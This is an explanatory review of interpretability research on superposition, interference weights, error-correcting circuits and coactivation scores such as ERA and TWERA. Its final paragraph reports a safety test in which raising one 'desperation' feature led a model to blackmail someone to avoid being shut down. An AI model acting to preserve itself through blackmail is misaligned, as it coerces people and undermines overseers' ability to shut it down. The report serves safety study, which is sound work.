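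*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives the exact share of a feature's reading that comes from interference, for any number of features whose joint variation fits into the available dimensions. If feature i has a direction of length ℓ, its reading in the best linear network is ℓ²a_i from the feature itself plus (1 − ℓ²)a_i from interference. The squared lengths of all directions sum to only the number of dimensions, so weight decay favours this arrangement over filtering.

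To test whether nonlinear networks use this, the researchers trained autoencoders on real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a corpus of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words, and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. The autoencoders had the same form as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and compressed each list to between 200 and 1,000 numbers. Because the features were the words, the researchers knew exactly which features were present in each example.

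The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members showed the effect most clearly. When the network received one of these words alone, it recovered almost none of the word's variance, but in real passages it recovered more than half. In 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction compared with presenting the word alone. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU filtered out the false reading for the same feature.

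The twelve months formed a circle that reflected how often they occur together, with January closer to February and December than to August. No two months were orthogonal, yet a separate linear decoder without a ReLU recovered 98% of their variance. "Christmas" lay near the months it occurs with, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", but the contributions from all twelve months nearly cancelled. A passage that listed every month would therefore not make the network output "Christmas".

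How much a network relies on helpful interference depends on how many dimensions it has. In a simpler test, twelve artificial features were correlated in a circle. ReLU networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the circle, those with six to ten stored the features in pairs of opposites and filtered the interference, and those with twelve gave every feature its own direction. In the word model, clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU, and more than half of the vocabulary was in neither group.

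These results differ from Elhage and colleagues' earlier finding that features which occur together tend to have orthogonal directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments, the features varied in too many independent ways for a few dimensions to capture, and compressing correlated pairs would have made the two features in each pair indistinguishable. In text, a few patterns account for much of the variation.

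Words in a passage are much simpler features than those of a language model, and these autoencoders use the same directions for writing and reading. The researchers also don't have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. Still, the experiment shows that a network can benefit from interference on ordinary inputs, so calculating the total interference on a reading isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful. The benefit depends on the usual correlations between words. A network that detects "Beatles" partly from the words around it will misread the word in an unusual context.

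### Noise over many layers

A deep network reads features, computes new ones and writes them back many times, so errors in one layer become inputs to the next. Suppose every layer rounds readings above 0.5 up to 1, rounds the rest down to 0, and writes the result along fresh random directions. With 50 active features out of a million in 4,096 dimensions, the first layer adds about 3 false activations. These count as active features in the second layer and increase its noise, so the next four layers add about 6, 14, 90 and 6,000. With 25 active features at the start, the first layer has about a one in 13,000 chance of adding any false activations. Rounding prevents errors from building up only if the noise starts well below the threshold.

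Theories of computation in superposition concern how large a calculation a network can carry out reliably under this constraint. They usually describe the calculation as a Boolean circuit, a series of layers whose gates combine features that are either present or absent. A typical gate is AND, which outputs 1 when both inputs are present.

Hänni and colleagues require every reading of a feature to be within a small error of 0 or 1. They prove that if a plane separates the inputs that have a feature from those that lack it, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the plane, there may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two such features separable. To compute ANDs, their networks connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features of a pair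 gives the AND of that pair. Other active features sometimes trigger the same neurons, causing errors that could grow exponentially over many layers.

To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It works as follows, for k active features and d neurons:

- The network assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign, plus or minus, for each.
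- The layer reads each feature, with some error, and adds the reading to that feature's neurons with these signs.
- Each neuron's total should be a small whole number, and a staircase function built from ReLUs rounds it to the nearest one between −2 and 2. This removes errors smaller than 1/3.

The rounding fails if the noise on a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if three or more active features share a neuron, since their total may then fall outside that range. The corrected readings have an error of √(k/d) up to a logarithmic factor, the same size as the noise in the simple formula. This error no longer depends on how the earlier errors arose.

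The noise limit determines how many features the circuit can have per layer. With n features, each neuron is used for about n/√(kd) of them, and each of those adds a reading error of about √(k/d). Because the errors have random signs, the total noise is about √(n/√(kd)) × √(k/d), which stays below 1/3 if n is less than d^1.5/(9√k). A network of width d can therefore compute circuits with about d^1.5 features per layer, up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on k. The theorem holds for circuits whose number of layers grows as any fixed power of the number of features, with two network layers per circuit layer, and for all but a negligible fraction of inputs with few active features.

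The growth rate is a poor guide to the limit for a network of a particular size. For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000, but with 16 active features the rough limit above is about 7,300 features, less than twice the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues also point out that the theorem has only a proof sketch and that some of the supporting material is still a draft.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) instead remove the noise completely after every step. Their method gives each AND a random set of neurons, called its channel. Both inputs of the AND write 1 to every neuron in the channel, and a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU gives 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Channels overlap, so some neurons receive unwanted contributions. The next step averages each channel, which dilutes errors that affect only a few of its neurons, and writes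 the results into new random sets. A threshold then restores exact zeros and ones. Because the output has no error, any number of these steps can follow one another. This method suits inputs that take part in few ANDs, and the construction uses separate procedures for the others.

A network needs on the order of √n × log n neurons to compute n ANDs in this way, and Adler and Shavit also prove that no method can do much better. A network design that can compute any ordered list of n ANDs needs a different parameter setting for each list, and specifying a list takes on the order of n log n bits. With a fixed number of layers, each a d × d matrix, and a fixed number of bits per parameter, the network has on the order of d² bits, so it can compute at most about d²/log d features. This resembles the earlier result that the noise on virtual weights depends on the ratio of connections to matrix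 entries. Shi and colleagues note that the limit applies to designs that must handle every list, so a network specialised for one list may need fewer neurons.

The main version of this construction allows only two active inputs. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about k × 2^k and a logarithmic factor. The factor k × 2^k is about 10,000 for 10 active inputs and has more than 60 digits for 200. So exact correction is possible for very sparse inputs, but the construction does not show how a language model with a hundred or more active features could achieve it.

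There is some evidence that trained networks correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on the small language model GPT-2 in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output, while larger ones did. They consider this weak evidence of correction, and other mechanisms could produce the same flat regions. Adler and Shavit report that later work found channels like theirs in small networks trained by gradient descent. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Networks trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers trained on the fourth power of the error, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features, much like the random sets in the error-correction layer. That network had only one layer, so the experiment shows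 that training can find such shared codes but not that a network learns to correct noise between layers.

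## What counts as an interference weight

In a network with superposition, even the useful virtual weights come partly from overlap. In the pentagon example, the weights from features 1 and 2 were 1.31, but the target needed 1. To set interference aside, a researcher therefore has to decide whether to count a whole weight as interference or only part of it, and whether to judge the weight by its origin or its effect. Olah and colleagues propose two definitions that answer these questions differently. They call their note very preliminary and have low confidence in all its claims, but later work has built on its definitions and toy models.

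### Two definitions

One definition compares each virtual weight with its ideal weight, the value it would have in a larger network where every feature has its own dimension and training can set each virtual weight freely. The interference is the observed weight minus the ideal weight, so a single weight can be part functional and part interference.

The other definition needs no larger network. A virtual weight is classified by how the loss changes when that weight alone is set to zero. The whole weight is functional if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. When Olah and colleagues needed a yes-or-no label, they required a rise of more than 0.0001, so weights with a smaller benefit also counted as interference.

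The two can disagree for the pentagon's target feature. Suppose the target should equal x₁ + x₂ and has no bias. Each of the five source features is independently present on one input in ten, always at strength 1. The loss is the target's average squared error, which is 0.036 with all five weights in place.

| Source feature | Ideal weight | Virtual weight | Virtual minus ideal | Change in loss if removed |
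|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | +0.31 | +0.080 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.31 | +0.31 | +0.080 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.0003 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.62 | −1.62 | −0.017 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.0003 |

Both definitions count the weight from feature 4 as interference, since its ideal value is zero and removing it nearly halves the loss. They disagree about the weight from feature 3, which is −0.50. Its ideal value is also zero, so all of it is interference by the first definition, but removing it makes the loss slightly worse. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the target's input is 1.31 − 0.50 = 0.81, which is closer than 1.31 to the correct value of 1. The weight from feature 3 therefore partly corrects the error in the weight from feature 1. If the weights from features 1 and 2 were exactly 1, the weight from feature 3 could only do harm.

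The effect of removing a weight also depends on the data. If each feature is present on one input in five, features 3, 4 and 5 occur together more often and suppress the target too much. Removing feature 3's weight then lowers the loss by about 0.0025, so the same weight changes from functional to interference, even though feature 3's ideal weight is zero in both cases.

The definitions also differ on missing connections. Suppose the ideal weight between two features is 0.3, but the small network never learned the connection, so its weight is zero. Under the first definition, this weight has an interference of −0.3, while under the second there is nothing to remove.

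Turner, Wu and Batson use the second definition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a trained transformer. They define an interference weight as a linear interaction between interpretable components, passing through the residual stream, that is "either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior". They note that this definition classifies individual weights and does not look for a hidden difference between the model's weights and the real ones. It suits a researcher deciding which connections to leave out of an explanation. But each weight is scored with all the others in place, so removing several at once can have a different effect than their separate scores suggest.

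Both definitions take too much computation or memory to apply to every weight in a large model. Finding the ideal weights requires storing a table with an entry for every pair of features and training it on large amounts of data. Removing each weight and measuring the loss avoids storing the table but requires a separate measurement for every pair, which Olah and colleagues suspect takes even more computation. They worry that they will eventually need billions of features. They think researchers could still apply the definitions to a small number of weights in a real model and use the results to check scores that take less computation.

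### The logit weights that raised the question

The idea that many virtual weights are interference came from work on a one-layer language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained two such transformers, each with 512 MLP neurons, on the same dataset with the same settings except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's MLP activations, including a set of 4,096 features that they examined closely.

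In a one-layer model, a feature acts almost linearly on the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Each feature therefore has a virtual weight to every token in the vocabulary, called a logit weight, which is how much the feature raises or lowers that token's score. The feature affects the logits through the MLP neurons and the residual stream. Features share dimensions in both, more tightly in the stream, so Olah and colleagues expect interference on these weights.

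A feature for Arabic script shows the pattern most clearly. Most of its logit weights cluster around zero, while a much smaller cluster of tokens that help to write Arabic has far higher weights. Bricken and colleagues then found the feature in the second transformer whose activity best matched it, with a correlation of 0.91. The Arabic tokens had high logit weights for both features, while the weights in the central cluster were relatively uncorrelated. They hypothesised that the central cluster was "weight interference", meaning that these weights would ideally be zero but could not be because of superposition. A Hebrew feature has a similar second cluster, made up of Hebrew characters and pieces of them, and a counterpart in the other transformer with a correlation of 0.92.

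For the base64 feature, the two clusters overlap. Bricken and colleagues explain that a token usually either occurs mostly in Arabic text or doesn't, whereas many tokens occur both in base64 strings and elsewhere. For example, "fr" appears in base64 but is also a common abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to raise its score only slightly. Some of the small weights near the interference are therefore probably functional, which is why no cut-off on size separates the two groups.

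This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Bricken and colleagues picked these features because a script or an encoding is easy to recognise automatically. They tested each feature's effect by switching off the whole feature and observing how the predictions changed. This confirmed that the Arabic feature helps to predict Arabic, but it did not test any single weight in the central cluster. The matching features were also similar but not identical, so some of the disagreement between their weights could reflect real differences between the two models.

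### Copying a hundred features through twenty dimensions

In a toy model, the researcher knows the correct connections. Olah and colleagues first used the copying circuit described earlier, in which Elhage and colleagues' network, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), approximates y = ReLU(x). They used 100 features, 20 dimensions and a density of 0.02, so each feature is present on 2% of inputs and about two are active at a time. Of the 10,000 virtual weights in U = WᵀW, copying needs only the 100 on the diagonal. If all the feature directions had length one, the other 9,900 would have a typical size of at least 0.20 by the Welch bound, a fifth of a copying weight.

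They stopped training before the network had converged, because the result then looked more like the language model's. They then coloured a histogram of all the weights by how much removing each one changed the loss. The histogram resembled the one for the Hebrew feature, although it pools the weights of all features, whereas the Hebrew plot shows one feature's weights to the vocabulary. The colours in the Hebrew plot also show whether each token fits the researchers' interpretation of the feature, rather than a measured effect on the loss.

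Olah and colleagues then trained a second copy with a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sampled training data, and plotted each weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The functional weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were independent between the two networks, so a large one in the first did not predict the corresponding weight in the second. This reproduces the pattern of the Arabic feature in a setting where the central cluster is known to be interference.

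When the networks trained for longer, the functional weights agreed perfectly but the interference weights still did not, though they became more structured. In related networks trained to convergence, the structure could be very regular. At a density of 0.25, the features formed pentagons like the one described earlier, whose unit-length directions allow only two values of interference. At a density of 0.001, there was no clean geometry, but the interference weights had a ceiling. Olah and colleagues do not explain the ceiling. One possible reason is that features this rare almost always occur alone, so a single negative bias removes every false reading as long as no positive overlap exceeds the bias in magnitude.

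Interference weights need not look like random noise, and comparing networks trained from different seeds can fail to expose them. The comparison relies on each network settling on its own arbitrary arrangement of features. If the data favoured one arrangement, both networks would adopt it, and their interference weights would agree along with their functional ones. Olah and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their second toy model.

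### A network in which the two kinds of weight overlap

The copying network is too easy a case because its functional weights are clearly separated from the rest. To reproduce the base64 pattern, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated computation, y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a fixed random table of connections and every entry of v is −0.1. The small network must approximate this with h = W_down x and y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b). It uses separate matrices for compressing and expanding because the connection from feature j to feature i in A generally differs from the one from i to j.

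The researchers wanted functional and interference weights to overlap strongly. They also wanted to compare two training runs with different seeds, which would be uninformative if both runs found the same ideal arrangement or if they made opposite all-or-nothing choices about which weights to keep. Finally, they wanted these properties to persist when training converged. Dividing A into blocks along its diagonal, with features connected only within their own block, achieved the first two goals but not the third. The blocks seemed to help most in stopping the two runs from finding the same arrangement.

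The network they plotted has 128 features in 16 dimensions and 8 blocks. Within a block, each entry of A is nonzero with probability 0.1 (their general recipe uses 0.5), and nonzero entries range from 0 to 1. Of the 16,384 possible connections, about 205 are real, or one in 80. W_up W_down passes through 16 dimensions, so its rank is at most 16. A has a much higher rank, so the small network can't reproduce it exactly. The spread of A's entries also makes overlap hard to avoid, since about a fifth of the real connections have an ideal weight below 0.2.

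Each input feature in this model is present 30% of the time, so about 38 are active on a typical input, more than twice the number of dimensions. Transcoder features in language models are active far less often. Olah and colleagues also chose the design because it reproduced the pattern they had seen. The model therefore shows that weight superposition can make functional and interference weights overlap in size, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a language model.

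*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), by other researchers, rebuilt the model from its written description, again with a 128 × 128 table of virtual weights, and reports that the setup reliably replicates the behaviour. The paper's method ranks the virtual weights, keeps the top ones and sets the rest to zero. For some numbers of retained weights, the loss was lower than that of the complete network. Some of the weights therefore harm this network, and because many were removed together, this is a stronger result than any test of one weight at a time.

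Olah and colleagues also compared the learned weights with the ideal ones in A and found shrinkage, where the network had learned some connections at less than their ideal strength. Under the ideal-weight definition, the missing strength is interference. A removal test would still classify a shrunken weight as functional if removing it raised the loss.

### Imperfect features and retraining

In the toy models the ideal weights A are given, but in a language model a researcher would have to find them by training the expanded network, in which every virtual weight is a separate parameter. Olah and colleagues say that interference weights disappear under this fine-tuning, but they add that the claim is simplified.

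Features from a sparse autoencoder often respond to more than one thing. The Hebrew feature, for example, is also weakly active on some text in other scripts. Suppose it has a small weight to an Arabic token only because the feature and the token share dimensions. On the occasional Arabic text where the feature is active, this weight might slightly improve the predictions, and training would then tend to keep it. Olah and colleagues suggest that a small penalty on the weights would be needed to remove such weights. The size of the penalty then partly determines which weights count as interference.

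Training can also change the features. If it adjusts more than one matrix of the expanded network at a time, it may use the extra capacity to put new features into superposition or to make existing ones respond to more things. The weights would then connect different features from those the researcher set out to study. Holding the features fixed prevents this, but training may still add connections that the original network did not represent, or restore shrunken weights to full strength. Both results are correct under the ideal-weight definition, but they don't help explain the original network because they describe a better one.

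As a practical alternative, Olah and colleagues propose learning a mask over the virtual weights, again with a small penalty. The mask only selects which existing weights to keep, so it can't introduce a connection that the original network lacks. This procedure is closer to the removal test, except that it covers all the weights together.

### Connections that share a weight

The ideal-weight definition also suggests that the network stores the ideal weights and that they could be recovered from it. Compressed sensing is a method for recovering sparse quantities from a few linear measurements. Most ideal weights are zero, so the method might recover them if connections simply added up in the compressed matrix, as Anthropic supposed in a 2023 note.

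But connections can share a weight, as in the earlier example where a single stored weight of 2 doubles two opposite features. Sharing can also be partial. If the two directions overlap by −0.5, storing each connection at strength 1.6 gives each feature a virtual weight of 1.6 + 1.6 × 0.25 = 2, where the added 0.4 comes from the other connection. By origin, that 0.4 is interference. But the total equals the ideal weight, so under the ideal-weight definition it contains no interference, and removing the weight would damage the network.

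Olah and colleagues note that one could treat a perfectly shared weight as a single meaningful unit, as some parameter decomposition methods would. They find this less natural when connections share only part of their weight, as in their second toy model. They don't offer a general rule for how connections combine.

Shared weights also limit what a researcher can do after identifying interference. The single stored weight of 2 produces four virtual weights. Two are +2 and correctly double each feature. The other two are −2 and run from each feature to the other's output, where they do nothing if only one feature is active but suppress the correct answer if both are. Deleting the −2 weights would lower the loss, but no change to the stored weight can delete them and keep the +2 weights. Turner, Wu and Batson make the same point about their transformer, where no edit of the original parameters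 removes just one virtual weight. A researcher can therefore leave an interference weight out of an explanation of the network, but the network will still use it.

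## Filtering weights by which features are active together

Researchers can't test every virtual weight in a large model by removing it, so they have looked for scores that take less computation. Several use coactivation, meaning that two features are active on the same token. A source feature changes a target's input only on tokens where the source is active. If the target is inactive on all of those tokens, the weight between them probably does nothing, and if that weight is large, it is probably interference.

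### Large weights between unrelated features

Ameisen and colleagues illustrated the problem with a feature from their 18-layer research model. They labelled it "Say a game name" because it makes the model more likely to output the name of a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that had no clear relation to games or were hard to interpret. Others connected it to features that made sense, including another "Say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee.

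To check whether the pattern held more widely, they took 1,000 features that mattered on addition problems, spread evenly over the layers, and computed all the virtual weights into and out of them. They also recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Most weights were small, and most of the smallest ones connected features that were never active together. So did a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. The researchers call this suggestive of interference but not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which those connections operate.

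Most pairs of features would be missing from such a sample by chance alone. The largest transcoder for this model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, so an average feature is active on about one token in 114,000. Two unrelated features that are each active this often would be active together on about one token in 13 billion. It is therefore more informative that many of the largest weights connect pairs missing from the sample, because training does not directly favor enlarging a weight that never affects the output.

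### Expected residual attribution

A pair's coactivation can also serve to rescale its weight. Averaging the attribution, which is the source's activity times the virtual weight, over many tokens gives a score for the connection, as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Ameisen and colleagues use two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

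ERA = E[1(a_j > 0) · a_i] · V_ij

TWERA = (E[a_j · a_i] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

Here a_i is the strength of the source feature i on a token, a_j is the strength of the target feature j on the same token, and V_ij is the virtual weight between them. E is the average over all tokens in a large sample of text. 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, so ERA is the source's average contribution per token, with tokens where the target is inactive counted as zero.

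TWERA instead averages the source's contribution across tokens, weighting each token by how active the target is. Ameisen and colleagues introduced this weighting because a feature's weak activations often have causes unrelated to its main meaning.

Suppose a source is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 2, and several targets have strength 3 whenever they are active. The scores depend on when each target is active:

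| When the target is active | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never with the source | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| On 0.5% of tokens, unrelated to the source | 0.8 | 0.00008 | 0.016 |
| On half of the source's tokens and nowhere else | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| On half of the source's tokens and on another 1.5% of tokens | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

In the third row, the source and target are active together on 0.5% of tokens. The ERA is 0.005 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.001. For TWERA, the average product of the two strengths is 0.005 × 2 × 3 = 0.03, and the target's average strength is 0.005 × 3 = 0.015. Their ratio is 2, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.1 gives a TWERA of 0.2. This connection outranks those in the first two rows on both scores, although its weight is an eighth as large.

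The fourth row has the same ERA but a lower TWERA, because the source is usually inactive when the target is active. If the source and target in the third row were both a hundred times rarer, the ERA would be a hundred times smaller, but the TWERA would stay at 0.2. ERA is therefore better for measuring how much a connection contributes across all text, and TWERA for measuring how much of a target's input comes from a given source.

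When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the "Say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of them were interpretable. The other game-name feature and the ultimate frisbee feature stayed on the list, and many unrelated features dropped out. This shows that the raw weights contain a usable signal, but because it is a judgement by eye about one feature, it doesn't show how reliably TWERA extracts that signal.

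An average can also hide the difference between frequent weak interactions and rare strong ones. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) apply a similar idea to the overlap between feature directions. They multiply the overlap by how often the two features are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. A pair active together on 1% of tokens with an average product of 1 then scores the same as an equally overlapping pair active together on 0.01% of tokens with an average product of 100. They recommend keeping the three factors as well as the total, which would let a researcher look specifically for rare but large effects.

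Their experiments also suggest that the result depends on how researchers extract the features. They trained several designs of sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. Some designs have no bias and must read each feature along the same unit-length direction they use to write it. These designs cannot offset the interference between two active features, so training pushes features that occur together towards orthogonal directions. Designs with a bias or separate reading directions kept more overlap between such features. Researchers could therefore find different amounts of interference in the same model if they use different autoencoders.

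### Narrow domains and single prompts

Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and look at fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features active on at least ten of these prompts. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form about 8.6 million ordered pairs, whereas ten million features would form a hundred trillion.

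Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for one of the numbers being added connected to features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The lookup features connected to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5.

Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could plot a feature's activity for every pair of numbers on a 100 × 100 grid. This grid describes the feature completely within this domain, and most domains of language have no equivalent. The researchers could then check whether each weight agreed with the grids of the two features it connects. Before they had the grids, they had mislabelled some features from ordinary text examples. For example, they thought the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" represented any sum ending in 5.

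The restriction requires each feature to be active on at least one prompt in the domain, but the two need not be active on the same prompt. It therefore keeps a connection through which one addition feature stops another from activating, which ERA and TWERA would discard. For the same reason, it can keep interference weights between addition features that are never active on the same problem.

An attribution graph restricts the analysis to a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge is an attribution, which here includes routes through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from any fixed bias or threshold. Inactive features don't appear, so nearly all interference weights drop out. ERA resembles an average of many such graphs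 that includes only the direct route through the residual stream.

Attribution graphs don't separate functional from interference weights among the active features. If 200 features are active on a token, the interference between them changes their inputs, and the graph correctly includes it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. That loss includes the combined effect of the many small edges removed.

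To check the graphs, the researchers switched off each feature on 20 prompts and measured how downstream features changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others on a given prompt.

### Small weights between related features

Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. They conclude that TWERA does more than remove large interference weights, because it relies heavily on coactivation and strongly changes which connections appear important.

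This is because coactivation can vary far more than virtual weights do. In the table above, the number that multiplies the weight is 0.02 for an unrelated target and 2 for a target that is active only with the source, a ratio of 100. For a source that is active on one token in 100,000, the ratio is 100,000. By comparison, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the median virtual weight from the token "IN" to the possible next tokens was about a third of the largest.

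TWERA can therefore rank a tiny weight between related features above a large one between unrelated features. A weight of 0.01 from the same source to a target that is active only when the source is active has a TWERA of 0.02, compared with 0.016 for the unrelated target with a weight of 0.8. Features for football and for the name of a football club would often be active together whatever the weight between them, so even an accidental weight could have a high TWERA.

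A high score also doesn't mean that a connection helps the model. ERA and TWERA measure how much a source contributes while the target is active, but an interference weight between two related features can contribute a great deal and still make the model's predictions worse. The scores also don't measure how much a change in the target affects the model's output, and that effect may be small.

Neither score covers routes through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues consider computing a separate set of weights for each head. Using these weights would require understanding when each head attends to which token, and the weights would still miss routes through several heads. The missing attention routes, along with interference, may help explain why the researchers found most connections hard to understand beyond single prompts.

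### Connections that silence their target

A feature that always silences another is never active at the same time as its target. ERA and TWERA are then exactly zero, as they are for two unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as a deep problem for any filter based on coactivation.

Silencing a feature can strongly affect a model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found features that make the model decline to answer, and features for well-known people and things that suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but an attribution graph of that prompt leaves them out. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing prompts about known names with prompts about invented ones such as "Michael Batkin". This works when a researcher already suspects what is being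 suppressed. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were switched off.

The scores also understate inhibition that only sometimes silences the target completely. In the pentagon example, the weights from features 1 and 2 each have an ERA of 0.119, those from features 3 and 5 each have −0.0086, and the weight from feature 4 has −0.0016. Feature 4's weight does by far the most harm because it switches the target off when the target should be active. Its ERA is still the closest to zero because ERA ignores every token on which the target is off.

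*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* solves this for individual weights by computing what the target's activity would have been without the connection. Suppose a source of strength 2 has a weight of −0.8 to a target whose other inputs add up to 1. The target's total input is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the target is inactive and the token adds nothing to ERA. Without the connection, the target would have strength 1, so the connection's effect is −1. The same calculation also corrects overestimates. If a connection adds 0.5 to a target whose total input is 0.1, ERA counts the full 0.5, but removing the connection would lower the target's activity by only 0.1.

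This method takes more computation than ERA and TWERA, for which a researcher can average the features' activity once and then multiply by the weights. The effect of removing a connection depends on the target's total input, so the researcher has to calculate it separately on every token where the source is active.

### Dependence on the sampled text

Virtual weights are the same for every input, but rescaling them by coactivation makes them depend on the dataset. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that this dependence limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method.

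The scores' dependence on the sample matters most for rare combinations of features. If two features occur together on one token in a billion, a sample of 150 million tokens has an 86% chance of containing no example. Both scores would then be zero, even if the connection is essential on those rare inputs. A larger sample reduces the problem but can't include situations missing from its source text. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a connection is harmless on unusual inputs.

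### Tests in toy models

Olah and colleagues tested four scores in a toy network where they could also measure the effect of removing each weight. The scores were the raw weight, ERA, TWERA and how often the two features are active together, a score that doesn't use the weight.

Olah and colleagues first compared the scores by precision, the share of selected weights that are functional, and recall, the share of all functional weights that are selected. They then argued that recall is the wrong measure, because losing an important weight is much worse than losing a marginal one. For example, if removing one of ten functional weights raises the loss by 0.05 and removing any of the others raises it by 0.0005, a score that finds only the first has a recall of 10% but accounts for 92% of the total effect. When they replaced recall with the total effect of the selected weights, which they call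 loss gain, the scores looked much more promising.

Loss gain adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which can differ from the effect of removing them together. In the pentagon example, removing either feature 3's or feature 5's weight alone raises the loss by 0.0003 while feature 4's weight is in place, for a total of 0.0006. Once feature 4's weight has been removed, removing the other two together raises the loss by 0.0019, about three times as much.

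*Matryoshka attribution* therefore adds the test described earlier, which measures the network's loss when only the highest-scoring weights are kept. The paper compares the four scores with methods that use the loss directly. One of these, expected gradients, estimates each weight's effect from the slope of the loss at random points between removing the weight and keeping it. The paper's own method learns a ranking of the weights. At each training step, it chooses at random how many weights to keep, keeps mostly those with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to lower the reduced network's loss.

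The methods that use the loss did far better than the four scores on both of Olah and colleagues' comparisons. Measured by loss gain, they came close to the ideal ranking, which uses each weight's measured effect. In the test that removes many weights together, the learned ranking did best. It also sorted the interference weights by how harmful they were, which the other methods did poorly.

This result is clear, but it comes from a toy network with 16,384 virtual weights, where learning a score for each is easy. A large transcoder has too many pairs of features for such methods, which is why the four simpler scores exist. The learned methods also have an advantage in these tests, since they train on the same loss that the tests measure.

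The toy network is also a poor test of coactivation. Each of its input features is present 30% of the time, so even unrelated features are often active together. For a given source, TWERA's multiplier is only about three or four times larger for a closely linked target than for an unrelated one, while in a language model the ratio can be many thousands. Coactivation could therefore distinguish linked features from unrelated ones much better in a language model. The toy features are also present independently of one another, so the tests don't include pairs that occur together because they share a subject, where TWERA can promote accidental weights.

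### Predicting which features steer a model

A more practical test is whether coactivation scores help predict what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an experiment on steering, which means artificially raising or lowering a feature's activity while the model runs. Two features often look the same in the text that activates them and the tokens they promote, but only one changes the model's answer when steered.

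For example, two features that generally respond to the word "green" were both active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. The researchers then ranked the features downstream of each by TWERA. The first connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes "green", and the second connected to features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

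The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one in each group that affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information given for each feature | Average position of the correct feature |
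|---|---|
| Text that most activates it | 0.457 |
| The same text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and its downstream features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The best result corresponds to an average rank of about 2.1 in a group of four, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens, but the predictions were still poor, and with only ten groups, part of the difference could be due to chance.

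The researchers also used the method to study several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a safety test where an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Raising the activity of that feature, but not of the others, led the model to blackmail.

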